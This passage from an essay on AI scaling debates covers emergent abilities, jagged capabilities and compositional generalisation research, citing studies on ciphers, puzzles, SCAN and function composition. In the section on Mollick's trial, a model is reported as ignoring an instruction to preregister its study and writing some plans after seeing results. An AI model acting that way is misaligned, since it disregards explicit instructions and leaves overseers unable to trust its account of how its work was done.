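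Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, but also that jumps occur in classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, strengthened the second point. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On MMLU, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. The probability assigned to the correct option, a continuous measure, followed the same pattern. Learning the multiple-choice format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because performance on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

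The metric explains many of the jumps, though apparently not all. For the wider dispute, whether anyone can predict a jump matters more than whether it is "real". The 20-step example shows why a score near zero is weak evidence of a ceiling. Du's results are a reason for caution on the other side, because steady progress in the average and on easier tests did not indicate when MMLU scores would start to improve.

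### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger language models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks. In 2022 Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and colleagues ran a contest to find such tasks, the Inverse Scaling Prize, and chose eleven winners. One task asked the model to end a well-known saying with an unexpected word, for example to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models had learned the saying better, so they were more likely to write "fonder". This was a problem for the claim that scale improves everything, because the error came from predicting common text, which is what training rewards.

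Jason Wei and colleagues then tested the eleven tasks on PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell as models grew but rose again at the largest size, and on one it improved throughout. Wei and colleagues suggested that small models guess, medium-sized ones are capable enough to be misled by a distraction in the task, and the largest can ignore the distraction. If so, a decline in performance may be temporary and reverse with more scale. Performance on the other four tasks still got worse with size, so scale had not fixed every such failure by 2022.

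### Adding reinforcement learning and longer thinking

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 concern pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since then, companies have also scaled up reinforcement learning and the length of the chains of thought that models write before answering. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published curves showing that accuracy on the AIME rose with the computation spent on reinforcement learning and with the computation spent on thinking before answering. This fits Sutton's lesson quite well, since a model that tries several approaches and abandons the bad ones is doing a kind of search.

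The 20-step problem shows how much thinking time could matter. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves only 12% of the problems. If it detects every mistake and retries the step once, with the same chance of success, its accuracy per step rises to 99% and it solves 82%, with no change in its knowledge. But the calculation assumes that the model can detect its own mistakes, and if it can't, extra thinking will help much less.

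Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a co-author of Kaplan's paper, argued a version of the updated view in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls. He wrote that scaling up training smoothly improves results across a range of cognitive tasks, and that reinforcement learning was a new stage of training that could be scaled up in the same way, with spending on it still low. In 2020 Gwern had asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race towards models a hundred times as large, trained on images and video as well as text, and combined with agents that learn and plan. According to an October 2025 editor's note in Gwern's essay, it roughly did.

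This makes the view more plausible as a forecast but harder to test. The original claim had a formula and one measurable quantity. The new one covers several kinds of training, and a company can change all of them between two models, so outsiders can't easily tell which change closed a gap. The same change has hurt the sceptics' forecasts. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a post written after GPT-3 appeared, predicted that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities, and that "little will come of it." The second prediction looks wrong now that models have reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, although the author was writing about models that only predict text.

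### Data, cost and the "age of research"

Hoffmann and colleagues' projections show why text might run out. By one of their methods, the right amount of training text is 26.5 trillion tokens for a model with one trillion parameters and 292 trillion for one with ten trillion. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, so the larger model would need nearly all of it.

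Developers can reuse text to some extent. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that up to about four passes over the same data worked almost as well as fresh data, and that further repetition helped less and less. Developers can also train on text written by other models, or use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. These replies are fairly convincing for mathematics and code, but weaker where answers are hard to check.

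Computation may be the tighter limit. Training the ten-trillion-parameter model would take about 30,000 times as much computation as Chinchilla. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, the loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the computation reduces it by only 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. Kaplan's formula has no *E*, though he and his colleagues acknowledged that the trend must flatten eventually. Under the corrected Hoffmann formula, training a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters on ten times its data would take a hundred times the computation and lower the loss from 1.97 to 1.89.

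Defenders of scaling reply that small reductions in loss can matter a great deal, as the comparison with Gopher suggests. They can add that researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, as they did with Chinchilla. But this second reply concedes something to the critics, because if progress depends on a steady supply of better methods, scale is necessary but accounts for only part of the progress.

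Ilya Sutskever made roughly this point in November 2025. He co-founded OpenAI, and Gwern's essay had named him among the believers in scaling. He told Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that AI was now returning to an "age of research", this time with big computers. He doubted that a further hundredfold increase would transform everything, and thought that models still generalise far worse than people do. His doubts carry more weight than a long-standing critic's would, though he was also running a new company that had bet on research. Progress in the following year was fast, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores showed, but this doesn't settle who was right, because companies were changing their methods and spending more at the same time.

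### Results that would count against the scaling view

A single flat curve wouldn't refute the case for scale. GPT-3's results on Word in Context were flat up to 175 billion parameters, and anyone who had concluded that larger models would do no better would have been wrong. But if defenders can always ask for another tenfold increase in scale, no result could refute their claim. They need to say in advance how much more computation a skill should require, and which changes in method they would still count as scaling.

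The strongest evidence against them would be a skill that stayed level on fresh questions through several generations of models, even though developers were trying to improve it and had increased pre-training, reinforcement learning and thinking time a hundredfold. Accuracy per step would be a better measure of this than scores on complete answers, which can stay near zero while the model is improving. If accuracy per step settled at 0.97 and more computation no longer raised it, the model would solve only 54% of 20-step problems and 5% of 100-step ones.

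A growing gap between the loss on familiar and unfamiliar text would also count against the view. Kaplan and colleagues found a roughly constant gap, which is compatible with steady improvement on both. If the loss kept falling on familiar text but stopped falling on unfamiliar text, the average could go on improving for years without models getting any better at handling unfamiliar text.

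## The case that ability grows but stays uneven

Some people accept the scaling curves and still expect the gaps in models' abilities to last. They don't expect progress to stall, and many think models will overtake people at most things. But models get good at tasks with plenty of data and feedback, which are often not the tasks people find easy, so at any moment their abilities will look uneven to us.

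In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, the policy researcher Helen Toner suggested that AI may keep getting better and also "keep sucking in important ways". She objected to extending a trend to its end point and ignoring what happens along the way. For example, some people say that today's weaknesses won't matter once AI can automate the research that fixes them. Toner granted that they might be right, and that AI could be very disruptive long before then. She focused on the order in which abilities arrive and how long the gaps between them last.

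Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slower change. In a 2025 essay they called AI a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread, partly because organisations adapt slowly. Their argument is mostly about adoption, so it could hold even if models became equally good at everything. People who agree that AI will stay uneven can therefore still disagree about how fast it will change the world.

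### How often a task appears in the training data

A person who can decode a message by shifting every letter back three places in the alphabet can also do it with a shift of two, which is no harder. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) suspected that language models would be better at the three-place shift. The models are trained to predict internet text, which contains many examples of that shift, used by Julius Caesar, and very few of the two-place shift. They tested this idea on GPT-4 with several pairs of tasks.

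| Task | More common version | Correct | Rarer version | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoding a message | Shift of three | 76% | Shift of two | 2% |
| Forming a word from a list of words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Converting a number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

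Sorting backwards is probably not inherently harder for GPT-4 than sorting forwards. In a further test, GPT-4 sorted numbers and scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order. Those two orders came up about equally often in a large sample of web text, whereas alphabetical order came up about 150 times as often as its reverse.

The answer's own probability mattered too. GPT-4 could reverse a list of words 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence, but only 53% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. For a coded text *c* and a possible message *m*,

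*P*(*m* | *c*) is proportional to *P*(*c* | *m*) × *P*(*m*)

The first factor on the right measures how well the message fits the code, and the second measures how likely the message is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong message, so the second can't affect the answer. But suppose a model decodes imperfectly, and the right message fits the code only 10 times as well as a wrong one. If the wrong message is 50 times as likely in ordinary writing, it comes out 5 times as probable overall. A model can behave as if it did this calculation without literally doing it. GPT-4 once decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but almost entirely wrong.

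McCoy and colleagues claimed that rare tasks are harder for models than common ones, not that models can't do them. They had mostly asked for answers without a chain of thought. A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of the reasoning model o1. At first the gap between common and rare tasks seemed to have gone, with the model scoring 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

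But two scores that close to 100% can't differ much. When the researchers made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 again sorted substantially better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable. GPT-4's range had been 51% to 13%, so o1 did about as well on the least probable messages as GPT-4 had on the most probable. Accuracy rose a great deal and the unevenness reappeared on harder problems, roughly as this group would predict. o1 is two years old, though, and current models may score far higher on all of these tests.

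### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

Outsiders can only estimate what a commercial model's training data contain. The science writer Aatish Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* by training a small language model from scratch on data he generated himself. He used the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order.

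Bhatia turned the puzzle into a language with seventeen symbols: one for each tile, one for the gap and a full stop. The first sixteen symbols of a sentence describe the starting board. Each later symbol shows the next tile to move, and the full stop marks the end. He picked a million starting boards at random, had an ordinary program solve each one, and trained the model to predict the next symbol in the solutions. The model had no other training, so it learned the puzzle only by imitating the program.

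He then tested the model on 3,000 new boards. It made exactly the same moves as the program would have on 2,996 of them, solved two more with different moves, and failed on two. Memorising can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and the model had trained on a million. Most people would say that it had learned to solve the puzzle.

Next, Bhatia gave the model a board one move from being solved. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

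The cause was the random choice of starting boards. Only about one board in three million is within twenty moves of the solution, so a million random boards will probably include none. Each solution in the training data passed through a nearly solved board just before the end, but only after a long series of moves. The model had almost certainly never been trained on such a board as the opening sixteen symbols, so it had learned what to do with one at the end of a game without learning to recognise it at the start.

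This model's failure shows that missing data alone can make a model good at tasks people find hard and bad at tasks they find easy. The model is very small, with no chain of thought and no chance to practise, so its failure doesn't show that leading models fail for the same reason. But something similar may happen with ordinary text, because people seldom write down what everyone knows. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) describes a question that the software engineer Anuradha Weeraman put to several chatbots. He needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. Many web pages recommend walking short distances, but presumably very few mention that a car has to be at the shop to be repaired.

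### Letters inside tokens

Another proposed cause is the way software cuts text into tokens. A word such as "strawberry" may reach the model as one or two lists of numbers rather than as letters. This is a popular explanation for why chatbots used to miscount its r's.

McCoy and colleagues checked how much of their results tokenisation could explain by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token. The models got 99.8% and 99.9% right, so they had the spellings available. They may still have trouble using them in the middle of another task, but a shift of two requires no more spelling than a shift of three, so tokenisation can't easily account for a drop from 76% to 2%. A reasoning model can also write a word out letter by letter before working on it. Of the proposed causes, tokenisation seems the least likely to remain a problem.

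### Checkable answers and company priorities

Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, a post from November 2025, gives the best-known explanation of why progress is uneven now. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, if attempts are cheap enough to make in large numbers, and if some automatic process can reward them. Mathematics and programming meet all three conditions, so models improve at them quickly and may pass the best experts. Other skills have to come from imitating people or from what Karpathy calls the "neural net magic of generalization". (How far practice on checkable problems helps with anything else is a separate dispute.)

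This fits the slower progress on business strategy, where nobody can score a plan until years later, but not the miscounted coffee mugs, since counts are easy to check. By 2026 Karpathy had added a second factor, called "training attention" in the summary of an interview reposted by MarketNews. Models may improve slowly even at a task that is easy to check if no company has trained them on it. A firm that sells programming assistants has good reason to build thousands of programming exercises, but little reason to build exercises about steam.

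A reader's notes on the same event, dsebastien's *AI Verifiability as a Capability Ceiling*, give a longer version, in which capability is roughly verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the equation can only serve as a checklist. With four factors to choose from, people can explain almost any success or failure afterwards, and outsiders usually can't measure training attention because companies keep their training mixtures secret. The account would be much more convincing if someone used it to predict which skills the next model would still lack.

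Toner adds that some jobs depend on information nobody has put into text, a cause of unevenness that better training might not remove. A programmer can paste a whole program into a model's input, but a colleague of Toner's who manages finances at Georgetown University has to deal with several awkward computer systems, partly outdated guidance, and officials who may or may not grant an exception. A company could perhaps build a model for that job, but it would have to redo much of the work for the next university.

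### Mollick's changing account of the gaps

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and co-authored the 2023 study that introduced the "jagged frontier", has described the gaps for several years. In April 2025, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), he called the best models of the time a "Jagged AGI". He said they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that users often needed expertise to tell where to trust them. In a later essay, *The Shape of AI*, he predicted that jaggedness would remain a big part of AI.

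In November 2026, after trying Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, Mollick wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that it was "almost" AGI, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He thought gaps remained, but that they no longer involved simple errors or made-up facts. When he asked for a website recreating a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but joyless. When he asked for something beautiful, the model produced a childish game about ringing bells. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

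He also asked the model for an original piece of research. It estimated that company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and that they fell by about 17% in Britain when the fee there rose from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the design was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

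Karpathy's account would predict the remaining weaknesses of taste and judgement, since no program can check whether a website is joyless. But Mollick may be too generous in saying that simple errors are no longer the issue. He asked the model to preregister the study, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and methods in advance. The model didn't follow this plain instruction, and it wrote some of the plans after seeing earlier results. No human had fully checked the paper's results either. Some leading models also still make very simple mistakes, as they did on the questions about mugs published the same month. Mollick's evidence is limited to his own impressions, as an experienced user, on tasks he chose himself.

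### Filling gaps, or patching them

Defenders of scaling reply that gaps like these don't last once companies notice them. Metz reports that by April 2026, many of the weaknesses that Karpathy and others had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone. The economist Alex Imas told him that "the valleys in the technology are closing". The steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores by November 2026 is one example. In the spring, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had kept mistaking unfamiliar games for Tetris or Breakout.

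Critics see the same record as a confession. A system with general intelligence, they argue, would not need its makers to find and repair its weaknesses one at a time. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told Metz that what AI has is "a lot of different skills". Gary Marcus, in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, gives an example from April 2026. Someone had sent him a labelled drawing of a bicycle, apparently to show that an old weakness was fixed. It looked good at first, but the label for the rear brake pointed at a gear. He then asked for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, which is much rarer on the internet, and got a worse result. (A tandem with luggage is also harder to draw, so the ciphers are a cleaner test of rarity.)

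Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that some people judge AI by its best performances and others by its worst, which partly explains why they read this record differently. But both sides also risk making claims that no result could count against. A defender of scaling can say of any remaining gap that companies haven't got round to it yet, and a critic can dismiss any closed gap as a patch, though people also learn many things one at a time. It is more useful to measure how far each fix improves performance on tasks it didn't target.

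### Telling lasting unevenness from lag

Writing new tests every year could show whether models' weak skills are catching up. Suppose that each year researchers write 100 questions that nearly all adults can answer, choosing topics at random rather than looking for failures, and publish them only after testing the models. In the first year, the best model gets 30 wrong. Two years later, the best model gets only 2 of those old questions wrong. If it gets 10 of the new questions wrong, the weak skills were mostly late to develop and are catching up. If it gets 30 of the new questions wrong, companies have been fixing known faults while just as many unknown ones remain.

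Researchers could also repair one weakness and test the model on similar tasks. They could train a model on the two-place cipher and see whether it improves at shifts of five, eight and eleven. Or they could add boards that are one move from being solved to Bhatia's training data, then test the model on boards ten moves away. If the model also improves on the similar tasks, gaps will close much faster than anyone can list them. If it improves only on the task it was trained on, companies will need nearly as many repairs as there are tasks, and the critics will be right in practice. The experiment is easy to run on a small model like Bhatia's but much harder on a leading one, because companies rarely disclose what they added to the training data between versions.

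## Combining known steps in new ways

It is easiest to find out whether networks recombine what they have learned when researchers have written all the training data themselves. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, did this with SCAN, a miniature language of movement commands. (This is the result that Marcus cited in 2018.) SCAN has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands, and a network has to translate each command into actions:

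- "jump thrice" becomes jump, jump, jump.
- "jump left" becomes turn left, jump.
- "jump around right" becomes turn right, jump, four times over.
- "jump left after walk twice" becomes walk, walk, turn left, jump.

Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of the then-standard recurrent networks, which process a command one word at a time. They split the commands into training and test sets in several ways, with very different results.

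| Test commands | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on that command only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on that command only by itself | 1.2% |

On the random split, a network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% of the others right. This is weaker evidence of recombination than it seems, because a random split leaves most test commands with close relatives in the training data. The length split removes some of those relatives, and accuracy fell sharply. Some of the errors came from ending the answer at the wrong point, since the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% when the researchers set the answer's length for it.

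Anyone who knows what "walk twice" means and learns "jump" can understand "jump twice", and the systematicity argument is about this ability. The networks mostly lacked it. They did far better with "turn left" because many other commands, such as "walk left", also involve turning left, so they had trained on that action in combination with others. When Lake and Baroni added eight combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it rose to 88.4%. The networks therefore learned to combine the new verb gradually, from examples, whereas a rule such as "do whatever comes before 'twice' two times" would have covered every verb at once.

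The test may have been too hard, as Lake and Baroni admitted, since nothing in the training data shows that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), therefore tested networks on new arrangements of words they had already seen in combination, and again found that they failed to learn the rules. A high score on SCAN isn't conclusive either. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) reversed the task, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions, and found that those that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reverse.

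### Practice at learning small languages

Training directly on the skill may work where ordinary training doesn't. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a small transformer on 100,000 miniature languages, each with its own rules. Made-up words stood for coloured discs or for operations on them. In one language "dax" might mean a red disc and "fep" might mean "repeat three times", so "dax fep" meant three red discs. Each input contained solved examples and a new string to translate. Because "dax" could mean something else in the next language, the network had to infer its meaning from the examples each time instead of memorising it.

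They gave 25 people one such language to learn. The people translated 80.7% of the new strings correctly and the network 82.4%, with similar kinds of mistakes. The researchers had put humanlike mistakes into the training data, which makes the similarity less impressive. On SCAN's "jump" test, an ordinary transformer got 99.27% of the commands wrong, while one trained with a version of the new method got only 0.22% wrong. On SCAN's length split, however, the transformer with the new training got every command wrong.

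Lake and Baroni said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but at least two groups have disputed this. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) compared the languages while ignoring which word stood for which colour or operation. They found that 179 of the 200 supposedly new languages in the validation set had a combination of operations that was already in the training set.

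In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) then tested the published network on 100 new strings, each with every possible assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 strings right under every assignment and 25 wrong under every assignment. One string it often got wrong had the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", for which the correct answer is three blue discs followed by red, blue, red. Accuracy on strings of this form was 62% when green replaced blue and 16% when yellow did, although the choice of colour should make no difference.

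Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that the network had no such trouble with a nearly identical string, in effect "blue surround blue after blue thrice". That comparison is a little unfair, because the answer is six blue discs and a network that mixes up the colours still gets it right. Their tests of repetition are more damaging. The operations in training had all produced between two and eight discs, and the network could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once. New networks trained without any operations of length four couldn't reliably handle that length, even though their training included lengths three and five.

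This resembles Marcus's 1997 networks, which copied even numbers but failed on odd ones. It is also consistent with Lake and Baroni's 2023 statement that their method does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation it was not trained on. Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't try their new strings on people, but few people who can repeat a disc eight times would probably fail at nine. They also renew Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection that behaving systematically is not the same as explaining systematicity. The 2023 experiment showed that an ordinary transformer with no built-in symbols can learn to recombine known steps, but this ability stopped rather abruptly outside the range of its training.

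### Knowing both facts but missing the answer

Large language models train on far more varied text, which may cover nearly everything that people ask. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on questions that join two facts. The models often failed to combine facts they could state separately. For example, a model might correctly say that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that John Boyne was born in 1971, but fail to say when the book's author was born. Press and colleagues defined the compositionality gap as the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it gets both steps right, so missing knowledge can't be the cause.

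*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models using sums, translation, and questions about books and parks.

| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, with 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, R1 | 41% | 31% |
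| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Scale helped, but less and less, and there was no improvement between Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version with 405 billion. The prompts asked for the answer straight away, so most of these models could not write down "John Boyne" first. The reasoning models could, and o4-mini closed much of the gap. They did not close it completely, but Khandelwal and Pavlick limited them to 2,000 tokens of reasoning and used only 400 questions, and the models are now well over a year old.

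Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked inside a small version of Llama 3 by converting the numbers in its intermediate layers into the words they most resembled. When the model was asked for the Spanish translation of an English word's opposite, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it was asked for the birth year of a film's director, the right year often appeared with no trace of the director. The model seemed to have gone directly from film to year, so a correct answer to a two-step question doesn't prove that the model took two steps.

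### When a new sequence computes an old function

The same problem can mislead researchers who control the training data completely. In November 2026, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that small transformers often pass tests of recombination without recombining anything. They trained the networks on sequences of operations on strings of letters, then tested them on sequences absent from the training data. The training data gave only the final output for the direct models, but also included the result after every operation for the step-by-step models.

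Three of their operations are sort, which puts the letters in alphabetical order, filter, which keeps only the vowels, and mode, which returns the most frequent letter. Here are two ways of applying them to "banana".

| Order of operations | After the first | After the second | After the third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sort, filter, mode | aaabnn | aaa | a |
| Mode, filter, sort | a | a | a |

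Suppose the training data contains the first order and the test contains the second. A direct model may have learned to answer the first by returning the most common vowel, without learning what sort, filter and mode each do. The same method gives the right answer to the second, so the researcher records a successful new combination. Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences that compute the same function composition equivalent. The equivalence can also be partial. For "pepper", the first order gives "e", while the second gives nothing, because the most frequent letter is "p" and filter removes it.

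Other reorderings do change the function. A fourth operation, shift, replaces every letter with the next one in the alphabet. Applying shift, then filter, then mode turns "banana" into "cbobob", then "oo", then "o". Applying filter, then mode, then shift turns it into "aaa", then "a", then "b". Learning only the overall effect of one order doesn't help a model compute the other.

Pruthi and colleagues built two datasets to separate these cases. Their diverse dataset uses six ordinary string operations, including the four above, and contains many equivalent sequences. Their uniform dataset uses six random substitution tables that each replace every letter with another. Different sequences of tables almost never have the same overall effect, so there are almost no equivalences to exploit.

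On the uniform dataset, the direct models got 0% of new sequences right, even when a sequence had only two operations. The step-by-step models were nearly perfect. When the researchers added an operation that does nothing, the direct models' accuracy rose sharply, because moving that operation around creates new sequences with the same effect as old ones.

On the diverse dataset, the researchers varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in the training data. They had to decide how often two sequences must give the same output to count as equivalent, and this decision mattered a great deal.

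| Agreement needed to count as equivalent | Direct models' accuracy with no equivalents in training | Accuracy with equivalents for every test sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of inputs | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

A researcher who removed only the near-identical functions, as in the bottom row, would report 84% accuracy and conclude that the network could combine operations in new ways. When the more loosely related functions are removed too, accuracy is 4%. A network that had learned the operations themselves would do about equally well in every row, even the top one, which is arguably too strict because it removes functions that agree on as few as one input in a hundred.

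The direct models that scored zero on the uniform dataset were trained only on whole sequences and final outputs, so they had no examples of one table applied by itself. Calling the tables "known steps" is therefore generous, and a person given the same data would also struggle to work them out. The step-by-step models had the same network design but were trained on the result of every step, and they succeeded. So the failure comes from the lack of information about individual steps in the training data, not from an inability of transformers to chain steps together.

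### Where each step has appeared before

The step-by-step models had a weakness too. They did well on new sequences of the same length as those in training, but much worse as the length moved away from it. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this mainly to module coverage, meaning how well the training data cover the positions and neighbours that each operation has in the test. They measure the mismatch in positions with

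*D* = (1/*k*) Σ*ⱼ* Σ*ᵢ* *P*_test(*i*, *j*) × ln[*P*_test(*i*, *j*) / *P*_train(*i*, *j*)]

- *k* is the number of positions in a sequence.
- *P*_test(*i*, *j*) is the share of test sequences that have operation *i* in position *j*.
- *P*_train(*i*, *j*) is the same share in the training data.

If the shares are identical, every logarithm is zero and so is *D*. If there are only two operations, and sort comes first in 90% of training sequences but 10% of test sequences, the first position contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76, before averaging. As *D* increased, accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model, and it fell faster on the diverse dataset, where equivalences encourage shortcuts. On that dataset, the step-by-step models sometimes wrote a wrong intermediate result and still gave the right final answer.

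These findings cut both ways for earlier research. Some successes of direct models may have been equivalences that nobody noticed. Some failures may have come from poor coverage, in networks that could have learned the steps from better-arranged data. SCAN's "jump" looks like an extreme example. The word occurred in training only as a complete command, never next to "twice" or "left". (Those networks were recurrent, so this is an analogy and Pruthi's experiments don't establish it.)

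Most of this evidence comes from three-layer transformers, though a twelve-layer version behaved similarly. Pruthi and colleagues also gave the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 extra training in predicting the output of short programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks. Accuracy rose substantially on functions when the extra training included another program that did the same job, but barely rose on most others. This suggests that the effect isn't confined to small networks, but real programs differ in many ways at once, and the researchers don't claim that equivalence explains the whole gain.

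### Leaving the combining to a program

Even a leading model can lose accuracy when one prompt combines tasks that it can do separately. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts and put several of them in one prompt. The questions were unrelated, so the model didn't have to carry a result from one to the next. Claude Opus 5's accuracy still fell by about seven percentage points when a prompt contained ten graduate-level science questions.

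The cause seems to be that models reason less about each question when a prompt contains several. In the median case among the models and datasets that Li and colleagues measured, the amount of reasoning per question was proportional to *k*^−0.54, where *k* is the number of questions. With ten questions, each gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. That is enough for easy questions but not for those that need long reasoning. This is a weakness, though not the one Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, and users can avoid much of it by asking hard questions separately. Claude lost only 0.9 points on the whole set of science questions when given six per prompt.

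A program can do that separating. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab argued in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026) that a suitable harness lets a model handle unfamiliar tasks by turning them into familiar ones. Their main example is the Recursive Language Model, which keeps a long document outside the model's input. The model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of a model, and combines the answers. If the task is to label thousands of short questions by type, for instance, each copy needs to handle only a few.

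Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks, with and without the harness, and tested it on versions two to 64 times as long. With the harness, scores on the long tasks rose along with scores on the short ones. Without it, the model improved much less on the long tasks than on the short ones. The method of splitting up the work also carried over from labelling questions by type to labelling spam.

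The bare model was at a disadvantage because some of the long tasks exceeded its normal text limit, which the researchers had to extend. Their explanation is also partly circular. They say that each call to the model is "locally in-distribution", but they count a prompt as in-distribution if the model can answer it reliably, whether or not the training data contained anything like it. The practical result doesn't depend on this explanation, and it is another success for a hybrid of network and program.

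### Testing models with secret training data

Experiments with known training data support the critics' claim that ordinary training on final answers often fails to produce rules that a network can reuse anywhere. They contradict the stronger claim that networks can't recombine known steps at all, since networks of the same design did so when trained step by step. This partly supports the defenders of scaling, because reasoning models write out their steps and broader training covers more cases. But the networks in these experiments kept failing on cases their training didn't cover, and nobody outside the companies that build the leading models knows which cases those models' training leaves out.

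A test can get round this by using steps that didn't exist when the model was trained. Researchers could generate several random operations, explain them in the prompt, and check that the model applies each one correctly on its own, say 99% of the time. They would then ask it to carry out sequences of these operations, chosen so that no two sequences have the same overall effect. If combining steps adds no difficulty of its own, errors will merely accumulate, and accuracy should be about 98% for two steps and 94% for six. A model that scored only 60% on six steps would have a problem that better knowledge of the individual steps couldn't fix. Running the test with and without written steps, and with and without code, would show whether the network or its tools did the combining.

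This would not test facts stored in the model's weights, where Press and colleagues found their gap. To test those, a company would have to put invented facts into the training data. One document could say who wrote a made-up novel, and another could give the writer's birth year. The company would later ask the model what year the novel's writer was born. If models answered such questions as reliably as they recalled the two separate facts, the critics would have lost this part of the argument.

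## Long chains of reasoning

The small transformers that learned to carry out new sequences of operations did so by writing down the result of each step. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they require, suggests why this matters so much.

A person given five different cups in a row and a list of swaps, such as "second and fifth", can find the final order by making the swaps one after another, so a list twice as long takes twice as long. A transformer that answers immediately puts every list through the same number of layers. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but theorists doubt that any fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length.

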